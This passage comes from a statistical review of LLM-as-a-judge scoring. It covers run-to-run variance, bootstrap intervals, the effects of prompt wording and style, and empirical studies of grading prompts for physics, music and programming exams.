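Variation between runs can also be used to find answers that a person should check. *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (Chen and Wan, 2024) tested this on three exam questions from an introductory physics course. One asked whether two swimmers reach the same speed on a straight and a curved water slide of equal height. Students explained their reasoning, and GPT-4o awarded 0 or 1 for each of three rubric items, such as mentioning conservation of energy.

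GPT-4o graded every explanation five times at temperature 0.8, and the most common set of three marks became the grade. This grade matched the human graders' marks better than single runs did on all three questions. To measure the disagreement between runs, Chen and Wan used normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 n}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of runs that gave a particular set of marks and $n$ is the number of runs, here five. $H$ is 0 if all five runs agree and 1 if they all differ. A split of four to one gives 0.31, and a split of three to two gives 0.42. Chen and Wan set the threshold at 0.4, so in practice an instructor would review an explanation whenever fewer than four of the five runs agreed.

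This meant reviewing 10% to 15% of the explanations, and it caught about 40% of the likely errors, which Chen and Wan defined as grades that differed from those of both human graders. Reviewing the same number at random would have caught only 10% to 15% of them, so an instructor who uses the warning sign finds roughly three or four times as many likely errors for the same number of reviews.

Comparing the runs did not flag about 60% of the likely errors, because at least four of the five runs gave the same wrong grade. To find those errors, an instructor has to check some of the unanimous grades too. The method also needs a temperature above zero. With direct scoring, the token probabilities from a single run can provide the same kind of warning.

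## How to tell a better prompt style from noise

Suppose a researcher scores 200 essays with a direct prompt and again with a CoT prompt. The direct scores correlate with the teachers' marks at 0.67 and the CoT scores at 0.70. CoT may be the better style, but the gap could also be due to chance. Another run of the same prompt would give slightly different scores, another 200 essays might suit the direct prompt better, and other teachers would have given the same essays different marks.

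The same judge's measured error can change a good deal depending on which human ratings it is compared with. To check their ratings of philosophical critiques, Cooper and colleagues had four to six people rate each of 52 critiques and then discuss their disagreements for seven or eight hours. GPT-5's average gap from the human ratings, weighted across several criteria, was 0.206 for the main rater's first ratings and 0.169 for the average of everyone's final ratings.

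Errors in the human scores affect both prompt styles, so they usually shrink a real gap instead of creating a false one. Cooper and colleagues estimate that, on the full set of critiques, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with the human ratings at only about 0.85. A true gap of 0.05 between two styles would then be measured as about 0.04. But an error that the human scores share with one style can make that style look better than it is, for example if the teachers give higher scores for length and one of the prompts leads the model to do the same.

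### How far an agreement figure can move by chance

The uncertainty from the sample of answers is easy to calculate for a correlation. One converts $r$ to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, adds and subtracts the margin, and converts back:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{margin} = \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With a correlation of 0.67 and 200 answers, $z$ is 0.81 and the margin is 0.14. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.59 to 0.74, or about 0.08 either side. Its width includes the effect of chance in the judge's scores, since every score in the calculation contains some, but that effect can't be separated out from the interval alone.

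Suppose that repeated scores of one answer have a standard deviation of half a point, and that the answers' long-run average scores have a standard deviation of one point. The reliability of a single run is then $1/(1+0.25) = 0.80$. An error of half a point matters to a student, but over 200 answers the errors largely cancel, so the average score of the whole set has a standard deviation between runs of only $0.5/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.035 points.

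The correlation with human scores also varies less between runs than single scores do. If the long-run averages correlate with the human scores at 0.75, the correlation for one run has a standard deviation of about 0.022 between runs. Someone who dismisses an improvement as "within run-to-run variation" therefore needs to use the variation in the agreement figure. The variation in single scores is not enough to judge by, because the same noise in each score affects the agreement figure less as the number of answers grows.

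The table shows how large a gap in correlation chance alone can produce between two equally good prompts. It assumes that both prompts score the same answers, and that each answer would get the same average score from both. Each range contains 95% of the gaps.

| Number of answers | One run of each prompt | Average of five runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.12 | ±0.06 |
| 200 | ±0.06 | ±0.03 |
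| 1,000 | ±0.03 | ±0.01 |

Chance could therefore easily explain the 0.03 gap between the direct and CoT prompts after one run on 200 essays, but it would be an unlikely explanation if the gap held over five runs of each prompt on 1,000 essays.

### Equal numbers of samples

Averaging several runs brings scores closer to human ones, as Yamauchi and colleagues found, so a comparison is unfair if one style gets more runs than the other. In the example, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an average of five runs a reliability of 0.95. The correlations with human scores are then

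$$r_{\text{one run}} = 0.75\sqrt{0.80} = 0.67, \qquad r_{\text{five runs}} = 0.75\sqrt{0.95} = 0.73$$

A style that gets five runs beats an equally good style that gets one run by 0.06, only because of the extra runs. Computing an expected score from the token probabilities gives an even larger advantage. In direct scoring, this is equivalent to averaging an unlimited number of runs, so a style scored this way would reach 0.75.

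*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, for example, compared eight direct ratings with three CoT runs for Opus 4.8. At the reliability assumed here, the additional ratings alone would raise direct scoring's correlation by about 0.02.

Comparing prompt styles with unequal numbers of scores is reasonable if the question is about cost. A school with a fixed budget may want to know whether five direct scores or one score with written reasoning gives better marks. That comparison shows which option is better for the money, but not whether reasoning makes the judge more accurate.

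Setting the temperature to 0 is not a substitute for repeated runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's probability of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, differences between questions contribute 1/12 to the variance of a question's score, and randomness in the model's answers contributes 1/6. At temperature 0, the model is always right or always wrong on each question, so randomness contributes nothing, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The total for a single run is therefore 1/4 at either temperature, but repeated runs can reduce it only at temperature 1.

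### Comparing styles on the same answers

If both styles score the same answers, an unusually hard set makes both look worse, and much of the luck in the choice of answers cancels. For any agreement measure that is an average over answers, such as the mean absolute error, Miller gives the standard error of the gap between A and B:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,r_{AB}}$$

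Here $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between the two styles' results across answers. If it is 0.5 and the two standard errors are equal, pairing halves the variance of the gap. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half. Pairing only requires keeping each style's result for every answer.

Pairing matters for Cooper and colleagues' comparison of judges with and without extended thinking on philosophical critiques. The intervals around their figures appear to reflect the sample of positions. They don't show how much a judge's error would change if it rated the same critiques again. The intervals overlap, but that doesn't show that thinking made no difference.

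Claude Sonnet 4 is a good case. Its ranking error was 0.098 without thinking, with a margin of 0.016, and 0.112 with thinking, with a margin of 0.021. Whether the gap of 0.014 is more than luck depends on a correlation that the two intervals don't contain:

| Correlation between results with and without thinking | 95% margin on the gap of 0.014 |
|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.026 |
| 0.5 | ±0.019 |
| 0.8 | ±0.013 |

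The confidence interval for the gap excludes zero if the correlation is above about 0.75. A correlation that high is plausible when one model rates the same critiques twice, so thinking may really have made Sonnet 4 worse. But this is one of ten pairs. Even if thinking had no effect on any of them, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level, assuming the tests were independent.

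*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared agreement among human examiners with agreement among judge models on essays from the Thai bar exam. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the examiners (interval −0.09 to 0.71) and 0.77 for the models (interval 0.54 to 0.91). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference, 0.03 to 0.76, excludes zero. The result is fragile because it is based on only 15 scored units.

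### The paired bootstrap

Correlation and kappa aren't averages over answers, so Miller's formula doesn't apply to them directly. A bootstrap does the same job by imitating the draw of a new sample:

1. Score the same answers with both styles, with several runs of each and the same number of samples per score.
2. From the 200 answers, draw 200 at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice and others not at all. Keep each answer's human score and its scores under both styles together.
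3. Draw the runs of each style in the same way, and average the scores from the runs drawn.
4. Calculate each style's agreement with the human scores and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps is the interval.

If the interval excludes zero, chance in the runs and the answers is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Drawing answers alone captures noise that affects each score separately. Drawing runs as well accounts for shifts that affect a whole run, such as a change in the provider's software. Drawing runs makes the interval a little too wide when there are no such shifts, and it helps little with only two or three runs.

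*Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026), from engineers at the job site Indeed, treats five runs on the same 200 answers as 200 clusters rather than 1,000 independent results, because outputs for the same input resemble one another. Several essays on one topic or several critiques of one position also form a cluster, so the bootstrap should draw whole topics or positions. Miller shows that ignoring clusters can make the standard error too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 when the calculation treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when it grouped them by passage.

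Failed replies can leave the two prompt styles scored on different answers. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which also used the philosophical critiques, left out any reply that didn't contain valid ratings. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, most of Qwen3.8-27B's replies ended in the middle of the reasoning, so the researchers raised the limit and reran the Qwen models on a smaller set. A CoT prompt is much more likely to have this problem than a direct one. If the long replies that fail are for the answers that are hardest to score, leaving them out makes CoT look better. Both styles should therefore be compared on exactly the same answers, and the results should include the number of failures.

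A repeated run sometimes returns a stored reply instead of a new one. When Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, first tried to measure run-to-run variation, 99.8% of the repeats were identical copies of earlier replies, saved by the software between the researcher and the models. Without a check of the reply identifiers, every judge would have looked perfectly consistent.

The number of answers needed depends on the smallest gap worth finding. Miller's formula is

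$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the gap, $\omega^2$ is the variance across answers of the difference between the styles' long-run results, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances between runs, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of runs. For a 5% test that finds a real gap 80% of the time, the factor $(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2$ is 7.85. More runs shrink only the two $\sigma^2$ terms. Once those are small compared with $\omega^2$, only more answers help.

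By the same reasoning, with the correlations in the table, it takes about 1,760 answers to find a gap of 0.03 with one run of each style, and about 375 with five runs of each. These are minimums because the table assumes that the two styles agree on every answer in the long run, which sets $\omega^2$ to zero.

### Picking the best of several prompts

People rarely try only two prompts, and the best score among several tends to overstate how good the winning prompt is. Suppose a researcher tests five equally good prompts and keeps the one with the highest agreement. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the true agreement is 0.67 for all five prompts and the standard deviation between runs is 0.022, the winner will score about 0.70 on average. With ten prompts, the average inflation rises to 1.54 standard deviations.

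Trying several judge models, temperatures or agreement measures and reporting the best has the same effect. The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of answers, then measure both it and the prompt it would replace on a fresh set. A drop on the fresh set is expected and doesn't mean the prompt has stopped working.

Before the release of Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used 4,676 Arena votes to estimate how much a developer's rating would rise from picking the best of 27 equally good versions. The gain was 45 points with human voters and 56 with one judge model and one prompt. Averaging over three judge models and five wordings of the prompt reduced the 56 points to 32.

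### When the wording is part of the noise

Everything so far treats each style as one fixed prompt, but a style can be worded in many ways, and rerunning one wording doesn't show how much agreement varies between wordings. If equivalent wordings of a style differ in agreement by a standard deviation of 0.03, a comparison of one direct prompt with one CoT prompt has a standard error of at least $0.03\sqrt{2} = 0.042$. More runs and more answers can't reduce that minimum, but using five wordings of each style would lower it to 0.019.

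Messing's paper gives a general method for finding out where such variation comes from. It treats a score as a sum of separate effects: the answer, the wording of the prompt, the judge model, the temperature, the run, and interactions such as one judge's particular reaction to one wording. At a single temperature, and leaving out the interactions with temperature, the variance of the average score is

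$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{aw}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_{aj}^2}{NM} + \frac{\sigma_{wj}^2}{VM} + \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{NVM} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{NVMR}$$

for $N$ answers, $V$ wordings, $M$ judges and $R$ runs. The subscripts stand for answer, wording, judge and run, a pair of letters marks an interaction, and $\epsilon$ covers more complicated interactions. Each term shrinks only with the numbers beneath it. The wording term has no $N$ and no $R$, which is why neither more answers nor more runs can reduce it.

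This example uses a single fixed judge, with variances of 1 for the answer, 0.01 for the wording, 0.10 for the interaction between answer and wording, and 0.25 for the run. The apparent standard error is what a researcher would calculate from the spread across answers without knowing that the wording matters.

| Design | Scores needed | Apparent standard error | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
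| 200 answers, 1 wording, 1 run | 200 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 200 answers, 1 wording, 5 runs | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 answers, 1 wording, 1 run | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 200 answers, 5 wordings, 1 run | 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Scoring more answers with only one judge and one prompt wording makes the result look much more certain than it is. Messing found that with 2,000 matches from the Chatbot Arena votes, a 95% interval from one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, instead of 95%, because the interval had narrowed around the wrong value.

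How much the wording matters varies widely. On 141 chatbot replies from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing used five wordings and three judges that classed each reply as safe or unsafe. These were the largest shares of the variance:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between replies | 20.8% |
| Judge's reaction to a particular reply | 16.7% |
| Judge's reaction to a particular wording | 12.4% |
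| Wording, averaged over judges | under 0.5% |

Changing the wording did move the judges' verdicts, as the second-to-last row shows, but the last row is small because the verdicts didn't all move in the same direction. These figures also appear to be shares of what is left after averaging over all the wordings and judges. If so, using one wording and one judge would multiply the choice-of-judge term by three and the judge-and-wording term by fifteen, making the second the largest of all. The figure of under 0.5% therefore offers little reassurance to someone with a single prompt and a single judge.

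The result also depends on which wordings count as equivalent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, differences among four wordings accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies to it ended before giving an answer. If Messing had counted those replies as wrong, wording would have accounted for 70% of the variance.

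Messing therefore requires equivalent wordings to keep the task, the rubric, the answer format and the amount of reasoning the same. Direct and CoT prompts differ in the amount of reasoning, so by this rule they aren't equivalent wordings, and the analysis should treat prompt style as a separate factor. A fair test would use several wordings of each style and check whether the gap between the styles is large compared with the differences among wordings of the same style.

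Whether differences in wording count as noise depends on the claim. If a school wants to know whether the specific prompt it plans to keep using is better than its old one, a paired test of the two is enough. A claim that CoT is better than direct scoring also covers prompts that nobody has tested, so the variation between wordings is part of its uncertainty. Most published comparisons of styles make this broader claim after testing only one prompt per style.

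### Reliability coefficients can't pick the winner

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why it is risky to choose the prompt style with the higher reliability coefficient when there are no human scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether short science answers contained each element on a list of ten. Zhu built the answers from known elements, so the correct verdicts were certain. The judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong on the 180 answers for which it gave all ten.

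Zhu then calculated three statistics that don't require knowing the correct verdicts, and recalculated them as if the judge had made no mistakes. The last two rows depend on the pass mark, which here is six elements out of ten.

| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Perfect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that are correct | 0.900 | 1 |
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.759 | 0.750 |
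| Dependability index | 0.516 | 0.541 |

KR-20 measures how consistently the ten elements rank the answers. It was nearly the same for a judge with errors and a judge without any, because it depends mostly on the answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, making the answers more varied in quality raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. The other two statistics also measure something other than the judge's accuracy, despite their names. The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how well the result would hold up with a different list of elements.

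Errors can even raise a reliability coefficient. When Zhu scattered errors at random at the same rates as the judge's, KR-20 averaged 0.470. With the judge's actual errors it was 0.522, because they clustered in certain questions and answers and made the verdicts look more consistent. A prompt style that makes a judge repeat the same mistake could therefore score higher on reliability. Zhu's check is to calculate any such statistic on correct verdicts as well, but someone who has correct verdicts can measure accuracy directly.

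When repeated runs use the same judge and the same wording, agreement between them measures only the randomness in the model's replies. Zhu recommends varying the prompt's wording instead, though Zhu's experiment used only one wording.

### Styles that separate systems

When a judge compares chatbots, a prompt style can also be better in another sense, by telling good systems from bad ones with fewer scores. Anand measured this with about 350,000 judgments. The main experiment covered 42 systems (14 models, each with three different prompts) and nine judges, with three runs of each judgment. The smallest difference between two systems that stands out from noise is

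$$\text{MDD} = 1.96\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{sq}^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_{sqj}^2}{QM} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{QMR}\right)}$$

for $M$ judges, $Q$ test questions and $R$ runs. The subscripts $s$, $q$ and $j$ stand for system, question and judge, and $e$ for the remaining noise. The first term is a judge's particular liking for a system. More test questions can't reduce it, just as more answers can't reduce the effect of wording.

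With one judge, one run and the usual number of questions, this smallest difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points. All 17 improvements reported on MT-Bench were below the smallest difference for that benchmark. Such a result can still be valid for one judge's scores, but it is doubtful evidence that one system is better, because another judge might reverse the order.

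On MT-Bench, Anand replaced a general rubric with the benchmark's own prompt, which uses a scale from 1 to 10 and gives reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. The share of the variance due to differences between systems, as the judges saw them, rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3. The prompt, scale and reference answers all changed together, so we can't tell which helped.

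Pairwise comparison separated the systems even better. With unlimited questions and a single judge, its reliability would level off at an estimated 0.99 (interval 0.93 to 1, based on 11 systems), compared with 0.80 for MT-Bench's own scoring prompt. But pairwise comparison also introduced position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is more than the median improvement of 7 points in 53 published comparisons of win rates.

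These results measure how consistently judges separate systems, but Anand had no human scores to check whether they separated them correctly. The choice of judges can also matter as much as the prompt. With the general rubric on MT-Bench, dropping three of the nine judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, raised the limit on reliability from 0.60 to 0.80.

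## How large prompt effects are in practice

Experiments on grading prompts report very different effect sizes. In some, the choice of prompt explains 1% or 2% of the variation in scores. In others, one added sentence makes a judge model give every student zero. Much of the difference depends on what changed in the prompt, and on whether the change moved all the scores together or changed how the answers ranked. Averaging over many models also makes prompt effects look smaller than they are for someone who uses only one.

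### Small effects on average

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of American primary-school mathematics lessons on qualities such as how well the teacher dealt with students' mistakes. They used a base prompt that asked for a number, a CoT prompt, and a retrieval-style prompt that added details from the rubric. They measured error as the squared gap between a model's rating and the learning gains of the teacher's students, both standardised. The prompt accounted for 2% of the variation in this error and the model for 7%.

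The 2% covers only the average difference between prompts across all models, lessons and qualities. Another 14% of the variation came from prompts changing a particular model's error on a particular lesson, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average. All the components that involve the prompt add up to about a quarter of the variation, excluding a remainder of 24% that mixes the highest-order interaction with noise. The 2% is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%, because three prompts are too few to estimate a variance well.

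Learning gains are also hard to predict. Even the expert observers' ratings had rank correlations of only 0.02 to 0.12 with them, so no prompt had much room to do better. But the CoT prompt did not measurably improve agreement with the experts either.

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, found the same pattern in about 1.07 million scores. Four open models used up to nine prompting strategies, including CoT, scored examples and an assigned role, on texts in 27 languages. These are the shares of the variance in scores:

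| Source | All tasks | Translation | Summaries | Question answering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 8.7% | 0.6% | 43.8% | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| Strategy, averaged over judges | 1.2% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Particular judge with particular strategy | 5.6% | 1.7% | 16.5% | 24.7% | 29.7% |

On every task, the value in the last row is larger than the one above it, so strategies did change scores, but differently for each judge. A good part of this probably comes from Gemma 3 with the plain zero-shot prompt, which gave question-answering texts an average of 2.29 out of 5, while average scores on that task were generally above 4.5. With the other strategies, Gemma 3's scores were in line with the other judges'. Most of the texts were also reference answers written by people, and nearly all of them deserved high scores. The table therefore mainly describes severity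 and is weak evidence of which strategy best separates good answers from bad ones.

Prompt changes can have little effect on newer judge models when the material is easy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity. They crossed three levels of prompt detail with four rating scales. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' average ratings were typically 0.11 points from the human average. For sentiment, Krippendorff's alpha between judges and humans was 0.96 at every level of prompt detail. For toxicity, on which people agreed less, alpha rose from 0.910 with the barest prompt to 0.941 with the longest, which added examples, scoring principles and a step-by-step procedure.

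Changing only the rating scale could have a larger effect, shifting a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points. On a scale from −3 to 3, the judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the models decide whether 600 answers to very hard questions matched a reference answer. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, and lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low made no difference. Detailed prompts reduced "leniency", the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer, by 28.9 percentage points. At 96.5% accuracy a judge makes about 21 errors, so the drop amounts to only about six answers out of 600. The true accuracy may be lower, because for 553 of the answers the correct label was the verdict that at least 90% of the judge set-ups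 gave, so an error that nearly all of them made would count as correct.

### Fifty-eight ways to ask for a number

All the prompts in *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) are versions of direct scoring. The task was to rate the research quality of 2,780 health and life-science articles from 1 to 4, using the title and abstract. The 58 prompts swapped "score" for "rate", "grade" or "assess", listed the permitted scores or left them out, allowed fractions, or mentioned that the rating was based on the title and abstract. One person's ratings served as the standard. Five of the six models scored every article once with each prompt, with these Spearman correlations:

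| Judge model | Worst prompt | Mean of the 58 | Best prompt | Scores averaged over all 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, expected score | 0.442 | 0.486 | 0.517 | 0.523 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, written score | 0.322 | 0.400 | 0.448 | 0.523 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.210 | 0.281 | 0.326 | 0.433 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.185 | 0.224 | 0.257 | 0.417 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.027 | 0.186 | 0.403 | 0.446 |
| Magistral Small | 0.013 | 0.081 | 0.206 | 0.286 |

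The paper concludes that the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of prompt, but it lists three of the six models tested as exceptions (Llama 4 Scout, Magistral and Gemma 3). With 2,780 articles, chance would move a correlation by about 0.04 either way, which is too little to explain why Llama 4 Scout was nearly useless with one wording and moderately good with another.

Small changes in wording can have such large effects because the judges used so little of the scale. With one ordinary prompt, Gemma 3 gave 2,643 of the 2,780 articles a 3. Its ranking depended on the other 137 articles, so a wording that made it slightly more likely to give a 2 or a 4 could change the correlation greatly. The expected score avoids much of this problem. For GPT-4.1-mini, it reduced the gap between the best and worst prompts from 0.126 to 0.075, and the worst prompt with expected scores did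 about as well as the best prompt with written scores.

Averaging over all 58 prompts beat the best single prompt for every model in the table, but the average used 58 scores per article and each single prompt used one. Gemma 3 allows a fairer comparison because each of its prompts was run ten times. In the 15 groups of similar wordings with complete data, ten scores from mixed wordings correlated with the human ratings better than ten scores from a single wording, by 0.026 on average. Repeating one wording added little because Gemma 3 rarely changed its score. Unless the prompt invited fractions, it did so on at most 5.4% of repeats.

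### Three strategies for marking music essays

*Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (Lin, Jin and Min, 2026) reports much larger differences. At a Chinese university, 300 music students analysed a movement of a piano sonata, and three teachers marked each analysis from 4 to 20. GPT-4o-mini marked the same analyses using three strategies, each run three times at temperature 0.9. With few-shot CoT, the model received scored examples and was asked for its reasoning. With retrieval, it received reference material on the subject. With self-consistency, it generated five evaluations, which were combined into one score.

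The table compares the median of the three runs with the teachers' average. We calculated the last column from the two before it. It shows the error that would remain if the same constant were added to every mark to bring the average error to zero.

| Strategy | Standard deviation between runs | Pearson correlation | ICC | Average error | Root mean squared error | The same, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
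| Few-shot CoT | 0.31 | 0.795 | 0.656 | −1.73 | 2.46 | 1.74 |
| Retrieval | 0.36 | 0.676 | 0.541 | +1.79 | 2.70 | 2.03 |
| Self-consistency | 0.10 | 0.547 | 0.539 | −0.08 | 2.71 | 2.71 |

The average marks from few-shot CoT and retrieval differ by 3.5 points, more than a fifth of the scale. Run-to-run variation can't explain this, since it shifts the average over 300 essays by only about 0.02 points.

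Self-consistency was the worst at telling good analyses from poor ones, though it looks best on average mark and repeatability alone. Its marks were neither harsh nor lenient overall, and they barely changed between runs, partly because each one already combined five evaluations. But its errors on individual students went in both directions, so adding a constant to every mark can't remove them. The few-shot CoT marks were harsh, but a simple correction would make them the most accurate by a wide margin.

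Lin and colleagues report that taking the median of three runs left the order of the strategies unchanged. First place did stay the same, as did the full order by Pearson correlation. On ICC, quadratic weighted kappa and root mean squared error, self-consistency was slightly ahead of retrieval on the first run and level with it or just behind on the median, but the two were too close for their order to mean much.

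The differences don't show how much reasoning helps, because there was no plain direct prompt for comparison and the methods also varied in other ways. The examples showed how strictly to mark, the retrieved material added information about music, and self-consistency changed how many evaluations went into a score. Lin and colleagues suggest that the judge was lenient with retrieval because it gave students credit for mentioning the right concepts, even when they used them wrongly.

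### Two sentences about withholding credit

The largest effect comes from an instruction a teacher might well add. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) used language models to mark a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had marked every script out of 35, and their marks differed by 2.61 points on average. The grading prompt contained the rubric, a reference answer and the student's code, and opened by calling the model "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The researchers then replaced this opening with three harsher sentences, which called the model a "HARSH teaching assistant", told it to award the minimum defensible score for incomplete or faulty work, and added "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

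With the harsher opening, 14 of 17 open-weight models had a mean absolute error of at least 8 points, about three times the gap between the human markers. Three of the 14 gave almost every student zero. Larger models weren't reliably more robust. The error of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, rose from 5.66 to 21.02, while that of the much smaller Gemma-3-12B rose from 5.20 to 8.77. Commercial models became harsher but remained usable. The error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 for GPT-5.5, from 3.54 to 5.17 for Claude Opus 5 and from 1.86 to 2.75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

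To find the cause, Habibullah and colleagues tested the two sentences on credit separately with three models. The errors are in points out of 35, and a judge that gives everyone zero has an error of about 26.

| Opening of the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral-Small-24B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, "strict but fair" | 7.49 | 3.66 | 7.31 |
| "HARSH" sentence alone | 9.37 | 5.62 | 8.46 |
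| With "minimum score" sentence | 15.55 | 10.33 | 23.45 |
| With "no partial credit" sentence | 12.92 | 26.04 | 26.04 |
| With both | 20.26 | 26.03 | 26.04 |

The harsh tone had little effect on its own, and softening it didn't help. Replacing the harsh adjective with "FAIR" while keeping both sentences left Mistral's error at 25.05. Two other strict-sounding openings, which asked for rigour or exactness but didn't mention withholding credit, each pushed only 2 of 13 models out of the usable range.

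The rubric awards points for each part of a task, so the sentence on partial credit changes the scoring rule and was bound to cause some loss of agreement with markers who used the original rubric. The new rule also depends on something the judge couldn't observe, because nobody ran the code for it and the prompt left out the output of the students' programs. But the new rule doesn't call for giving everyone zero. The human markers gave an average of about 26 out of 35, so much of the work must have been sound.

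Some models gave scores that contradicted their explanations. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored an answer to the first question zero, its explanation awarded points for parts of the answer 20% of the time. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the figure was 43%. In one case, an answer was scored zero although the explanation awarded it 10 points out of 12 and both human markers had given it full marks. Habibullah and colleagues list the score before the explanation when they describe the replies. If the models wrote them in that order, the explanation could not have affected the score.

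### Severity and ranking

On another exam, in machine learning, with 1,038 students and about 65 points, the same harsh opening made 10 of the 17 open-weight models worse and 7 better. Fifteen of the 17 had been too generous with the original opening, and the extra harshness counteracted that. The benefit depended on how lenient each judge was to begin with, so this result doesn't show that harsh instructions suit machine-learning exams in general.

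Gemini Flash-Lite shows how far a prompt can move marks without changing their order. These figures compare its total marks with the average of the two human markers:

| Exam and prompt | Average error | Mean absolute error | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, original | −1.78 | 3.34 | 0.84 |
| Computer vision, harsh | −5.44 | 5.75 | 0.83 |
| Computer vision, original with extended thinking | −0.15 | 2.05 | 0.92 |
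| Machine learning, original | +5.98 | 7.53 | 0.88 |
| Machine learning, harsh | −7.83 | 9.02 | 0.88 |

On the machine-learning exam, the harsh opening lowered the average mark by nearly 14 points, but the ranking agreed with the human ranking as well as before. Agreement did fall slightly on one computer-vision question, where the correlation dropped from 0.65 to 0.59, though this isn't visible in the totals. A teacher with some human-marked scripts could correct most of the shift by adding a constant. On the computer-vision exam, Mistral-Small-24B gave virtually every student zero, so its marks can't be corrected this way. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B gave zero to 88% of the students, so its marks can hardly be corrected either.

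Extended thinking improved the ranking, and noise is an unlikely reason because Flash-Lite, at temperature 0 without thinking, gave identical marks on all five runs of every answer. But the gain seems to depend on the judge. On the first 100 students, the stronger Gemini 3 Flash had an error of 1.23 without thinking and 1.39 with it, a difference well within the margins of error. Perhaps thinking helps a weaker model detect things that a stronger one detects without it.

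Removing the reference answer moved Flash-Lite's average error from −1.78 (slightly harsh) to +3.30 (lenient). Removing the general guidelines or the breakdown of points hardly changed its accuracy. Adding scored examples reduced mean absolute error by 0.31 points for Flash-Lite and 1.16 for Qwen3-Coder-30B. The marks in the examples came from Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate judge on this exam, so they led the weaker models to mark more like it.

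### Changes of form, information and rule

The large effects in these experiments mostly come from prompts that give the judge new information or change what earns a mark, for example by banning partial credit. The false solutions in the physics study, which multiplied the average error by two and a half, are an extreme case of new information. Neither kind of effect is evidence about the form of the prompt, such as whether it should ask the judge to reason before scoring.

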